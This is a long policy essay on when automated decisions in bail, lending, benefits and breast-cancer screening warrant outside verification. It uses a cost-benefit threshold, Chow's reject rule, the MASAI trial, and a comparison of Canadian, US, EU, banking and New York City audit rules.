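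Differences between judges can narrow the range of possible reoffending rates. Suppose the court assigns cases at random, and lenient judges release 700 of 1,000 comparable defendants, of whom 105 reoffend. If they release everyone the strict judges would, plus 100 more, those 100 account for 45 of the 105 who reoffend. The range for the whole group shrinks to between 10.5% and 40.5%. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used differences between judges in a similar way to study New York bail decisions in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. But this method can't show whether the 300 people whom even lenient judges detain would reoffend, and they may be the ones with the highest forecasts.

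An outsider can still corroborate the facts that went into the forecast. Court records can show whether an earlier conviction belongs to this man or to someone with the same name, and an employer can confirm that he has a job. Errors in these facts can move a person from one risk category to another. A psychologist who interviews him without seeing the score can give a separate opinion, but that opinion is also a forecast, and if the two disagree, no later event will show which was better.

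When a bank refuses a loan, it doesn't learn whether the applicant would have repaid it. It can find out for some applicants by approving a random 1% of those it would otherwise refuse and recording whether they repay. The bank would lose some money on the loans that fail. A court that released a random 1% of the defendants it considered dangerous would put other people at risk, which is a strong reason not to do it. The forecasts with the most serious consequences are therefore likely to remain the hardest to check.

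## How to decide which decisions need outside verification

Reviewing 1,000 refused loan applications from scratch would take the bank 667 hours, and many providers make far more decisions than that. Outsiders can't check every decision before anyone acts on it, so someone has to choose which ones they check. Seven criteria seem relevant, but each gives the wrong answer in some cases when used alone.

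### Where each criterion misleads

Whether a decision needs outside verification depends on both how serious it is and how likely it is to be wrong. Stopping someone's disability benefit is serious because she may lose most of her income. But if she wrote to the agency to say that she had gone back to full-time work, the decision is almost certainly right, and a check would add little.

A decision can do lasting harm even if it is later reversed and the money is repaid. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, US Supreme Court Justice Powell (1976) considered whether the government had to hold a hearing before it stopped a disabled worker's benefits. A worker who eventually won received full back payments, but the final decision came more than a year after the payments stopped. Powell cites figures from 1965 in which the median family of a disabled worker had $940 in liquid assets, and a family with so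 little could lose its home while it waited.

That a system affects many people is a good reason to audit it, but not necessarily to check each decision. If a faulty formula produces 100,000 debt notices, one audit of the formula can deal with all of them. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that government agencies can often reuse system-level evaluations like this, so the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the number of decisions. Counting people also gives too little weight to rare decisions, such as keeping one man in custody because of a forecast.

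Some errors come to light without an outside check, such as a loan to someone who can't repay. Others stay hidden, such as wrongly denying a defendant bail, an example from Cen and Raghavan's *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022). Hidden errors strengthen the case for an outside check only if the auditor can find them, and in a bail case the auditor may be able to do little more than confirm the facts in the file.

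A right to contest a decision reduces the need to check it beforehand, but only if people can use that right. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) discusses *Holmes v. Knodell*, a lawsuit over the US food-assistance programme SNAP, in which callers faced long waits and couldn't reach a live representative. Contesting a decision also takes evidence. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists disputes over automated benefit decisions. Challengers succeeded in Michigan, where they had full access, and failed in Indiana, where they had none, but challengers in California succeeded without access, so it isn't always essential.

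A provider's conflict of interest makes some errors more likely, but a provider without one can still be wrong. The bank gained nothing from the merged credit file, and it lost a customer who would probably have repaid her loan.

Novel cases are risky because a system may have learned little about them. But Cen and Raghavan point out that the people a rule doesn't fit aren't always unusual in the data. They give the example of a computer science department that chooses graduate students only by undergraduate subject and grades. The department may reject good applicants who studied something else but have relevant work experience, because its rule ignores that experience. These applicants look ordinary in the data, as does a merged credit file.

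### A rule that combines the criteria

A check before anyone acts on a decision is worth its cost when

*p d L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) *f F*

- *p* is the chance that the decision is wrong.
- *d* is the chance that the check catches the error if there is one.
- *L* is the loss that catching it avoids.
- *c* is the cost of the check, including delay.
- *f* is the chance that the check overturns a correct decision.
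- *F* is the loss from overturning a correct decision.

Severe and irreversible decisions have a high *L*. If an error would soon come to light anyway, or the affected person could quickly get it corrected, *L* is lower because the check avoids only part of the harm. Novelty and conflicts of interest raise *p*. When one audit covers many people, *c* is lower for each of them.

Suppose an agency is about to stop someone's benefit, and 4% of such decisions are wrong. An outside check catches 70% of the wrong ones. Each wrongful termination does $20,000 of harm through debt, eviction and illness. The check costs $150, including a short delay. It also overturns 5% of correct terminations, and each of these costs the agency $2,000 in payments to someone who isn't entitled to them. The two sides are:

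- Expected benefit: 0.04 × 0.7 × $20,000 = $560
- Expected cost: $150 + 0.96 × 0.05 × $2,000 = $246

The check is worth doing. Across 1,000 proposed benefit terminations, it would prevent 28 of the 40 wrongful ones and produce a net gain of $314,000.

A weak auditor can make checking cost more than it's worth. If the check catches only 30% of errors, the expected benefit falls to $240, slightly less than the cost. At the 5.9% detection rate of Ghanem and Al-Bander's modelled internal team, the expected benefit would be $47, which doesn't even cover the $150. The agency should then look for a better auditor before concluding that checking isn't worthwhile.

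Powell's opinion in the disability case weighs similar factors without putting numbers on them. A court must consider the private interest at stake, the risk of error and how much extra safeguards would probably reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost. The Supreme Court decided that the government did not have to hold a hearing before ending disability benefits.

A full hearing can fail a test that a quick check passes, partly because a hearing takes longer. Suppose the agency in the example had to keep paying $1,000 a month during a year-long wait for a hearing. It would pay an average of $11,520 per case (0.96 × $12,000) to people who weren't entitled to it, while even a perfect hearing would avoid an average of only $800 of harm per case (0.04 × $20,000).

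### Chow's reject rule

Researchers in pattern recognition have studied a similar choice for decades. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for when a classifier should decline to answer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains that, under this rule, the classifier abstains when the expected loss from answering is greater than the loss from abstaining.

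Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for abstaining. According to *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the classifier should then answer "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, answer "no" if it is below 0.2, and abstain in between.

The verification rule extends this to checkers that make mistakes. If the check caught every error and never overturned a correct decision, the condition would reduce to *p* > *c*/*L*, which is Chow's rule. In the benefit example, the agency would check any decision with more than a 0.75% chance of being wrong. With the imperfect check, the threshold is

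*p* > (*c* + *f F*) / (*d L* + *f F*) = 250 / 14,100 = 1.8%

The agency only needs to know which side of the threshold *p* is on, because it would order a check at either a 4% or a 14% chance of error. But a system's estimates may be too poor even for that. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule requires exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each type of answer. For benefits, this could mean one threshold for terminations and another for renewals. The 2018 paper instead limits how often the classifier may abstain, much as an agency might fund 100 checks a month and use them on the riskiest cases.

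### When the error rate is unknown or the loss is disputed

The provider usually knows the most about its system's error rate, but it also has a reason to understate it. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an AI reviewer checked short briefs containing nine figures each. When told that the drafter made errors at a tenth of the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The experiment used one AI model, so people may react differently, but it shows how a provider could weaken an audit by giving the auditor a low estimate.

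An independent auditor can estimate *p* by thoroughly reviewing a random sample of decisions. To show with 95% confidence that *p* is below the 1.8% threshold, the auditor would need to review 168 decisions and find no errors. It would be reasonable to require an agency that wants to skip individual checks to pay for those reviews first.

Until then, it seems better to overestimate the error rate than to underestimate it. Lijo models a worker who checks for longer when errors seem more likely. If an error takes five minutes to find on average, underestimating the error rate tenfold can add 33.5 minutes per task, including the time spent dealing with missed errors, while overestimating it tenfold adds about 7 minutes. These figures apply when errors are common enough for the worker to do some checking in either case.

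The loss is harder to measure, and the agency and its claimants may never agree on it. Lijo suggests reporting the value at which the decision would change. In the benefit example, that is $246 / (0.04 × 0.7), or about $8,800. The check is worthwhile if a wrongful termination does more harm than that, even if people dispute the $20,000 figure. The agency shouldn't decide alone whether the harm exceeds $8,800, because other people bear the loss. A regulator could hear from people whose benefits the agency had wrongly stopped, then set and publish a figure. Some governments avoid the calculation by assigning impact levels to whole types of decision.

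### Decisions that are owed a check

On one view, some people are owed verification of decisions that affect them, even if it costs more than it saves. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that New York City residents were entitled to a hearing before losing their welfare payments. The Court later distinguished disability benefits from welfare because welfare recipients live on the margin of subsistence, so an eligible person might have nothing to live on while she waits. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI and argues that people need a real chance to contest the evidence before they lose anything.

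Cen and Raghavan defend a related right to be an exception to a data-driven rule. When a decision could do serious harm, they want the decision-maker to presume that the rule doesn't fit the person, and to inflict the harm only when confident enough that it does. High accuracy isn't enough, because it shows only that the rule works well on average. They require more confidence as the risk of harm grows, and a cursory look may be enough for minor decisions. This right doesn't require an outside auditor, but an outside check is one way to show that the decision-maker took the care it does require.

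The two approaches conflict when checks are expensive. If each check in the benefit example cost $600, the total cost would be $696, more than the expected benefit of $560. The agency would skip the checks, and 28 people in every 1,000 would lose benefits that a check would have saved. Through no fault of their own, they would bear a large loss so that others could each save a small amount. But Powell warns that the cost of extra procedures may "come out of the pockets of the deserving". A programme with a fixed budget that spends $600,000 on checks has $600,000 less to pay in benefits.

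A reasonable compromise is to guarantee a check to anyone who could lose their liberty or means of subsistence, and use the calculation for other decisions. The guarantee would also have to cover the quality of the check. Otherwise, an agency could satisfy it cheaply by hiring an auditor who catches 5% of errors.

### What should trigger a check

The agency can check every decision, a random sample, the cases a risk score flags, or the cases people appeal. To compare these options, suppose that 31 of the 40 wrong terminations in every 1,000 are among 100 complicated cases, and that the risk score correctly identifies those 100. Suppose also a quarter of the people with wrong terminations appeal, along with 5% of the others, and half the harm happens before an appeal is heard.

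| Trigger | Checks | Wrong terminations overturned | Correct terminations overturned | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every decision | 1,000 | 28.0 | 48.0 | $314,000 |
| Random 10% | 100 | 2.8 | 4.8 | $31,400 |
| Highest-scoring 10% | 100 | 21.7 | 3.5 | $412,100 |
| Appeal | 58 | 7.0 | 2.4 | $56,500 |

Blanket checks catch the most errors, but the score trigger produces a larger net gain. Checking a simple case costs $249 and avoids an average of $140 in harm, because only 1% of the 900 simple cases are wrong. Blanket checks may also perform worse than the table shows. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that even careful reviewers skim when the consequences of a missed error feel remote. If the heavy workload led reviewers to catch 30% of errors instead of 70%, blanket checks would cost more than the harm they prevented.

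Random checks find few errors, but they show how common errors are across all kinds of cases. They may also make a provider more careful, because it can't predict which decisions the auditor will pick. The table leaves out both advantages.

Using a score to select decisions for verification works only as well as the score predicts errors. A score that contained no information about errors would do no better than random selection, and the agency would be less likely to notice. A provider that controls the score can also game it, just as it could game audits that tested only the factors a report called important.

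Appeals bring in the person who knows the facts best, but they come late and miss everyone who doesn't appeal. Their success rate is also a poor guide to the overall error rate. In the table, 9.4 of the 58 appeals succeed, or 16%, although only 4% of all terminations are wrong. In the disability case, the reversal rate was 58.6% for one group of appealed decisions and 12.2% for all denials, or 3.3% without the decisions that the agency had reversed at its first reconsideration. Powell was cautious about all of these figures, partly because claimants could submit new evidence on appeal, so a reversal didn't always mean that the original decision was wrong.

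The methods work better together. The agency could check the highest-scoring cases, a random sample of the rest and every appeal. It could also check in stages, automatically comparing every termination with payroll records and sending only the conflicting cases to a human auditor. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) develops a similar policy for statistical tests, in which the tester consults a cheap AI system or a person, passes some AI-scored items on to a person, and stops when there is enough evidence.

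### A breast-screening trial

The best evidence on score triggers comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that used an AI score to choose which breast scans got a second reader. Normally, two radiologists read every scan. In the alternative described in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, software called Transpara rated each scan's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans rated 1 to 9, and two read those rated 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on scans rated 8 or higher, but radiologists made every final decision.

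An early analysis covered about 40,000 women in the AI group:

| Risk score | Readers | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The 7% of scans with the top score contained 85% of the cancers that radiologists found. A second reading was therefore much more likely to be useful for these scans than for the rest.

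*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports detection and workload for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds two years of follow-up. The follow-up reveals interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear scan and the next screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of these cancers in each group.

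| Result | AI score decides on second reader | Two readers for every scan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers. The trial mainly tested whether the new method would raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This rules out an increase of more than 20%, but the apparent reduction could be due to chance.

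The trial doesn't isolate the effect of the trigger, because radiologists in the AI group also saw the scores and the marks, which may explain much of the improvement in detection. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's three reports measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Because at least one radiologist read every scan, the trial supports using a score to decide who gets a second check, but not who gets no human check.

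### When a system's own score can be trusted

The Swedish researchers could judge the score because they learned about cancers from biopsies, a cancer registry and two years of follow-up. The bank has no such record for the people it refuses, so it would have to compare its software's scores with the results of thorough outside reviews, including reviews of cases with low risk scores.

Those low-scoring cases matter because a score can be good at identifying errors that people would have found anyway. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of a screening model on past scans. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed or couldn't yet see at screening, the figure was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the older version. More than half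 of these cancers would therefore not have triggered a second reading. A second reader couldn't have found all of them. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which only 20–30% of interval cancers looked highly suspicious on the previous scan.

An AI score is safer when it can only add checks. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read every scan without seeing the AI's results. A scan with a high enough AI score went to a joint discussion even if both radiologists had cleared it. If the AI missed a cancer, the woman still had the usual two readings, whereas in MASAI a scan with a low score got only one.

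Missing scores should also trigger a check. Transpara couldn't rate 306 scans in the early analysis, and these got the standard two readings. The system needs new tests when its software is updated or when it is used on a different group of people. Lång and colleagues say any clinic using such a system needs to monitor its performance. They also warn that radiologists might come to rely on it too much.

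Even a well-tested confidence score can't reveal errors in the facts it is based on. The bank's software would give its refusal a high score despite the merged credit file, so a rule that sends low-scoring decisions for outside verification would miss the woman's case. An outside program that compared names, birth dates and addresses across her records might catch the error.

### Emergencies and late checks

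Sometimes waiting for a check causes more harm than the check prevents. If software warns that a patient may have sepsis, an hour's delay for an outside review could be far worse than an unnecessary dose of antibiotics. In that case, the doctor should act on the warning immediately, and someone should review the decision afterward.

A provider can often take a provisional step. A bank that suspects fraud can hold a transfer for a few hours and phone the customer, instead of closing her account. This limits the loss whether the suspicion is right or wrong. A provider could abuse the exception by calling every decision urgent, so provisional steps should expire by a fixed deadline unless someone outside the provider confirms them.

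A check made after a decision takes effect loses value as harm accumulates. Suppose the $20,000 of harm from a wrongful termination builds up evenly over ten months. A check that comes after *t* months can prevent only $20,000 − $2,000*t* of it. After about five and a half months, this falls below the $8,800 needed to justify the check. The hearings in the disability case took more than twice that long. Late checks are a poor substitute for early ones, but they can still be worth doing if they lead to back payments or reveal a fault that affects other people.

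### Human decisions

People's decisions are often subject to outside checks too, although providers may object that nobody demands one when a caseworker or loan officer makes the same decision as their system. European guidelines recommend two readers for breast scans because one radiologist misses cancers, and *Goldberg v. Kelly* required hearings for decisions that people made. The objection is still partly right, because the rule applies equally to people and programs, and people make many mistakes. Sánchez cites an estimate that about 5% of US outpatients experience a diagnostic error. If human decisions are wrong more often than automated ones and do as much harm, they need checks more.

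Cen and Raghavan argue that people's mistakes vary, while a popular program can repeat the same mistake everywhere. Suppose ten employers each have a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant. The chance that all ten reject her is about 6 in a million if their mistakes are independent, but 30% if they all use the same software. Sharing software also makes an audit more valuable, because correcting one program corrects all ten employers' decisions. An agency that replaces its caseworkers with more accurate software may need fewer individual checks than before, provided that someone independent has measured the error rates of both.

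## Where laws and standards require outside review

Official rules usually name a type of decision or set a threshold score, and require the same review for everything that qualifies. Few require anyone to estimate an error rate and weigh it against the cost of a check.

| Rule | What triggers review | Who reviews | What they review | Must use wait? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canada's directive for federal departments | Impact level 2 or higher | One expert, or two at level 4 | The system | Yes, until the department publishes the review |
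| US memorandum M-25-21 for federal agencies | AI output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects | Someone who didn't develop the system | The system | Yes, unless the agency waives it |
| EU AI Act | The use is on a high-risk list | Usually the developer itself | The system | Yes, once the duties apply |
| EU data-protection law | The affected person complains | A regulator or court | The explanation of one decision | No |
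| IEC 61508, a safety standard | A failure could injure people | A person, department or organisation, depending on the harm | The safety system | Yes |
| US guidance for large banks | The model matters to the bank's business | Objective experts, who may be bank staff | The model | Usually |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Software plays a large part in hiring or promotion | An independent auditor | Selection rates by sex and race | Yes |

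Of the seven, only EU data-protection law leads an outsider to examine an individual decision, and it does so only after the decision has taken effect.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers software that makes or supports decisions affecting people's rights, privileges or interests. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this includes software that only recommends refusing a benefit, so a department can't avoid the directive by having an officer make the final decision. The directive doesn't cover software that applies a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18. It also excludes the Canada Revenue Agency, which pays the country's main child benefit.

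The department first completes a questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for risk reduction deducts 15% from its risk score. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* gives the number of experts required at each level:

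| Level | Impact | Score | Experts who must review the system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Little or none | 0–25% | None |
| 2 | Moderate | 26–50% | At least one |
| 3 | High | 51–75% | At least one |
| 4 | Very high | 76–100% | At least two, who write separate reports |

Suppose a benefits system has a risk score of 95, or 56%, which puts it at level 3. If the department earns 62 of the 77 points for risk reduction, the score falls to 80.75, or 48%, and the system drops to level 2. With 61 points, it would stay at level 3. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required a human to make the final decision at levels 3 and 4 but not at level 2. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the amendments adopted in June 2025, kept that difference.

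The score also combines points for the decision and its impact on people with points for data, which would be better scored separately. Questions about the decision and its impact are worth up to 60 points, and questions about data up to 55. A system that scored all 60 points for the decision and its impact, but none for anything else, would score 36% and reach only level 2. Real systems will score some points elsewhere, but a department that uses simple, well-protected data could still get a fairly low level for a very serious decision.

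A more worrying rule in the instructions is that departments must choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. Suppose a system would score 50 points, or 30%, if the department knew every answer. If unknown answers lower the score by 8 points, it falls to 25% and the system moves from level 2 to level 1. Reviewers are supposed to check the questionnaire first and would be the most likely to notice the mistake, but a level 1 system has no reviewer. Giving unknown answers the highest score would be safer.

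The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a system that helps manage recalculations of benefit claims. The system scored 30 points under an earlier version of the questionnaire. This put it at level 1, which did not require peer review. Level 1 may well be right for a system that mostly affects the order of work, but no outside expert had to confirm that.

From level 2 up, the department chooses the reviewer and may pay them. The peer review guide treats payment as a potential conflict of interest, which the reviewer must disclose and the department must manage. It recommends reviewers from outside the department and warns that reviews could look biased if two departments review each other's systems. Reviewers should normally have at least five years' relevant experience. They can come from universities, other public bodies, civil society groups or private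 companies.

These experts examine the questionnaire and the supporting documents "without necessarily replicating the outputs", and get access to the model "where possible". A review could therefore satisfy the directive without anyone running a test application. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scales, an outside expert hired by the department would get a 2 for control, but no more than a 1 for evidence if they relied on the department's own records.

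The department must publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before the system goes into use, but it doesn't need the reviewer's approval. It can reject a recommendation if it gives a reason. A senior official considers the report before launch. Publication still puts some pressure on the department, because the public can see when it launches a system against expert advice, unless the summary leaves that advice out.

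A refused applicant may find the directive hard to enforce. Mabkhout notes in *Directive* that government directives of this kind lack truly binding legal status. The Treasury Board can impose consequences on a department that ignores this one, but that does not give the applicant a right to a review.

### US federal agencies

The White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* quotes the memo's definition of high-impact AI, which covers AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. According to ML Strategies, this single category replaced several tiers and covers decisions about access to education, housing, insurance, credit and jobs.

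The definition has one high threshold instead of Canada's four levels, which is simpler, but an agency can argue that a score was only one consideration among many. A caseworker who follows the score in 97% of cases could still say that she weighed it against the rest of the file. An agency that argues this should have to show how often its staff depart from the score and how often they catch its errors.

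An agency must test high-impact AI before using it and write an impact assessment. Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* lists the assessment's required contents, including the system's purpose, the quality of its data, its effects on privacy and civil rights, and an independent review. The reviewer must be someone "not involved in the AI development". A colleague in the same office could meet that condition, so the review may not be very independent.

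The memorandum has stricter testing requirements than Canada's peer review guide. An agency that can't see a vendor's code or model must either query the system directly or send the vendor test data and get the results back. Either way, the agency must confirm that the results come from the model it will use.

*Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* explains that agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document these practices, and must stop using AI that doesn't comply. The chief AI officer of the agency that wants to use a system can waive a requirement, including review, but the agency must make the waiver public and report it to the budget office.

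*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces this memorandum and its Biden-era predecessor to the same decade of work by civil society, industry and academics. Both memoranda require agencies to put minimum safeguards in place before they use AI. The requirement survived a change of administration, which suggests that the basic idea of checking AI before using it has support in both parties, even if they disagree about much else in AI policy.

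### The EU's high-risk list

The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including decisions about public benefits, credit, jobs, education, policing and asylum. A developer can claim an exemption if its system only performs a minor task, such as preparing files for a human to assess. Systems that profile people don't qualify for the exemption.

The EU AI Act doesn't require outside assessment for most high-risk systems. The developer of software that stops people's disability benefits, for example, checks its own system against the Act's requirements, draws up the technical documentation and declares that the system complies. Outside assessment is required mainly for biometric systems whose developers haven't fully applied the EU's official technical standards, and for AI in products that already need outside assessment under product-safety law. Those products include many medical devices,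 so software that reads breast scans may need an outside body's approval.

The Act's preamble justifies this choice by saying that existing certification bodies know product safety but have less experience with other risks from AI, so outside assessment should be limited at first. This was a fair point in 2024, when the EU adopted the Act, because requiring auditors who didn't exist would have caused long delays or bad audits. But auditors gain experience by auditing, so the EU could have started with a small group of decisions, such as those that remove someone's means of subsistence, and expanded the group as more auditors became available.

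The Act lets regulators examine a system later and demand its documentation, its training data and, if other tests aren't enough, its source code. This is better access than most outside auditors get, but the Act doesn't require regulators to examine any particular system, or to do so before anyone relies on it.

Public bodies, and lenders that use AI to score individuals, must also assess how a high-risk system would affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, examines where this duty came from and what a good assessment should contain. The organisation conducts the assessment itself and notifies the regulator of the results, so at this stage no outside reviewer checks whether it has described its system too favourably. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Rules on Impact Assessment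 of ADMSs Used by Public Administration*, which are a proposal and not law, include an article on expert audits.

The EU has also postponed the main duties, from August 2026 to December 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The 2024 text gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring systems already in use into compliance. A person who loses a benefit in 2026 therefore gets little protection from the high-risk rules beyond any preparations the agency has already made.

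### EU rights to an explanation

EU data-protection law already restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect someone. When the law allows such a decision, the person affected can usually demand human intervention, state their case and contest the result.

A company might try to avoid these rules by having one firm calculate a score and another make the decision. The EU's highest court limited this tactic in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data-protection authority (AEPD), explains that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the firm that receives it relies on it decisively. If a bank refuses almost everyone with a low score, the law still applies to the scoring firm, even if a bank employee signs the letters.

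The court's 2025 ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria requires the firm to explain its procedure so that the person can contest it, and to let a court or regulator examine any claimed trade secrets. The ruling also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to information if it would reveal a trade secret. A court or regulator must instead weigh the person's interests against the firm's in each case.

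This is real outside review of a single decision. A judge who doubts the firm's account can appoint an expert, as the Vienna court did, and the expert can compare the explanation with the firm's records. But the process starts only if the person complains, and most people won't sue over a €10-a-month phone contract. The process also doesn't suspend the decision, and the court decides what the firm must disclose, not whether the customer would have paid her bills.

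The AI Act adds a similar right for most of the high-risk uses it lists. A person affected by a decision can ask the organisation that made it to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Nobody has to check the explanation before she receives it.

### Independence that increases with the harm

Engineers have long tied the independence of a reviewer to the severity of a possible failure. The international standard IEC 61508, first published in 1998, covers electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. It requires a functional safety assessment, in which an assessor judges whether the system will reduce the danger as intended. The minimum independence of the assessor depends on what could happen:

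| Possible consequence | Minimum independence of the assessor |
| --- | --- |
| Minor injury | Independent person |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | Independent person or department |
| Several deaths | Independent department or organisation |
| Very many deaths | Independent organisation |

In the two middle rows, the choice depends on how new and complex the design is and how much experience the company has with similar designs. A familiar design can have the less independent assessor. The standard's parallel table for the design of the safety system itself uses the system's required reliability instead of the number of deaths.

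At least one assessment must take place before the danger is present, and the assessor can recommend rejecting the system. This goes further than Canada's directive, which requires two experts for the most serious systems but lets the same kinds of people review systems at every level. A comparable rule for automated decisions might let a colleague review software for small loans, but require a separate department for benefits and an outside organisation for anything that could put someone in jail.

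The standard is a limited model for automated decisions because it doesn't measure the harm of losing a home or an income. It also lets a large company use its own staff as the "independent organisation" if they have separate management and resources. That may be reasonable for a chemical company, since an explosion would also hurt the company and become widely known. But a wrongful benefit refusal mainly hurts the person refused and may never become public, so an internal assessor has less reason to be strict.

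### Effective challenge at US banks

US bank regulators took a different approach in 2011. In guidance known as SR 11-7, they asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning criticism by informed people who had no stake in the model's success and enough influence to get it changed. The reviewers could be bank employees. The guidance focused on their incentives, competence and authority. These criteria are useful for any auditor, because even a competent and honest reviewer can't improve a model if the bank ignores her.

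In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7. The regulators issued the new guidance jointly. Davis Polk (2026) describes it as more principles-based. The full text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge and still expects reviewers to have expertise, "sufficient independence" and the standing to get changes made. But several features make it a weak source of outside review:

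- It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.
- It isn't enforceable, and supervisors won't criticise a bank simply for departing from it. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that criticism will require unsafe practices or a breach of the law.
- It doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents. The regulators planned to ask for information about these separately.
- It lets banks choose how often to review a model, whereas SR 11-7 expected a review at least once a year.

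Banks should generally validate a model before first using it. If a business need is urgent, a bank can use the model first as long as it takes extra care, such as limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. This resembles the case for provisional steps in emergencies, but the guidance sets no deadline for finishing the validation. A bank could call a product launch urgent and leave the model unvalidated for months.

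The guidance also says that the quality of validation depends on its rigour, not on the bank's organisational structure. This is partly right, but structure affects whether a team reports what it finds. The guidance reflects this elsewhere, where it mentions conflicts between model developers and validators.

The guidance doesn't aim to protect the woman refused a car loan, which is the bigger problem for her. It defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". A model that wrongly refuses 2% of good applicants costs the bank a little profit on each, which the bank may consider immaterial. If the bank replaced its scoring model with a language model that reads the whole application, the guidance wouldn't apply, although other lending laws still would.

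### New York City's audit law in practice

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, provides the best evidence on what happens when a law requires an independent audit. An employer that uses a covered hiring or promotion tool must have an independent bias audit from the past year and publish a summary of the results. It must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

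The auditor can't be anyone who helped develop, sell or use the tool, or who has a significant financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the employer or vendor can choose the auditor and pay for the audit, so the law doesn't prevent the auditor from favoring its client.

The central figure in the audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate for a group / selection rate for the group selected most often

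Auditors calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Under the 80 percent rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied with the audit requirement, though the published ratio may be the basis for a discrimination claim.

The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good candidates or gives the true reasons for its decisions. A tool that selected people by lottery would have ratios close to 1 if enough people applied. The audit answers only part of the third question about the loan refusal, whether the system as a whole is acceptable, because it covers only sex and race.

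In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) tested whether employers were following the law. 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found audit reports for 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates for 13 (3.3%).

These numbers don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other evidence. An employer that gives a score the same weight as an interview doesn't need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this definition and don't have to tell anyone what they decided. Compliance could therefore have been anywhere from 4.6%, if all 391 employers used covered tools, to 100%, if only the 18 with reports did. Wright and colleagues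 call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell whether an employer without a report is following the law or ignoring it.

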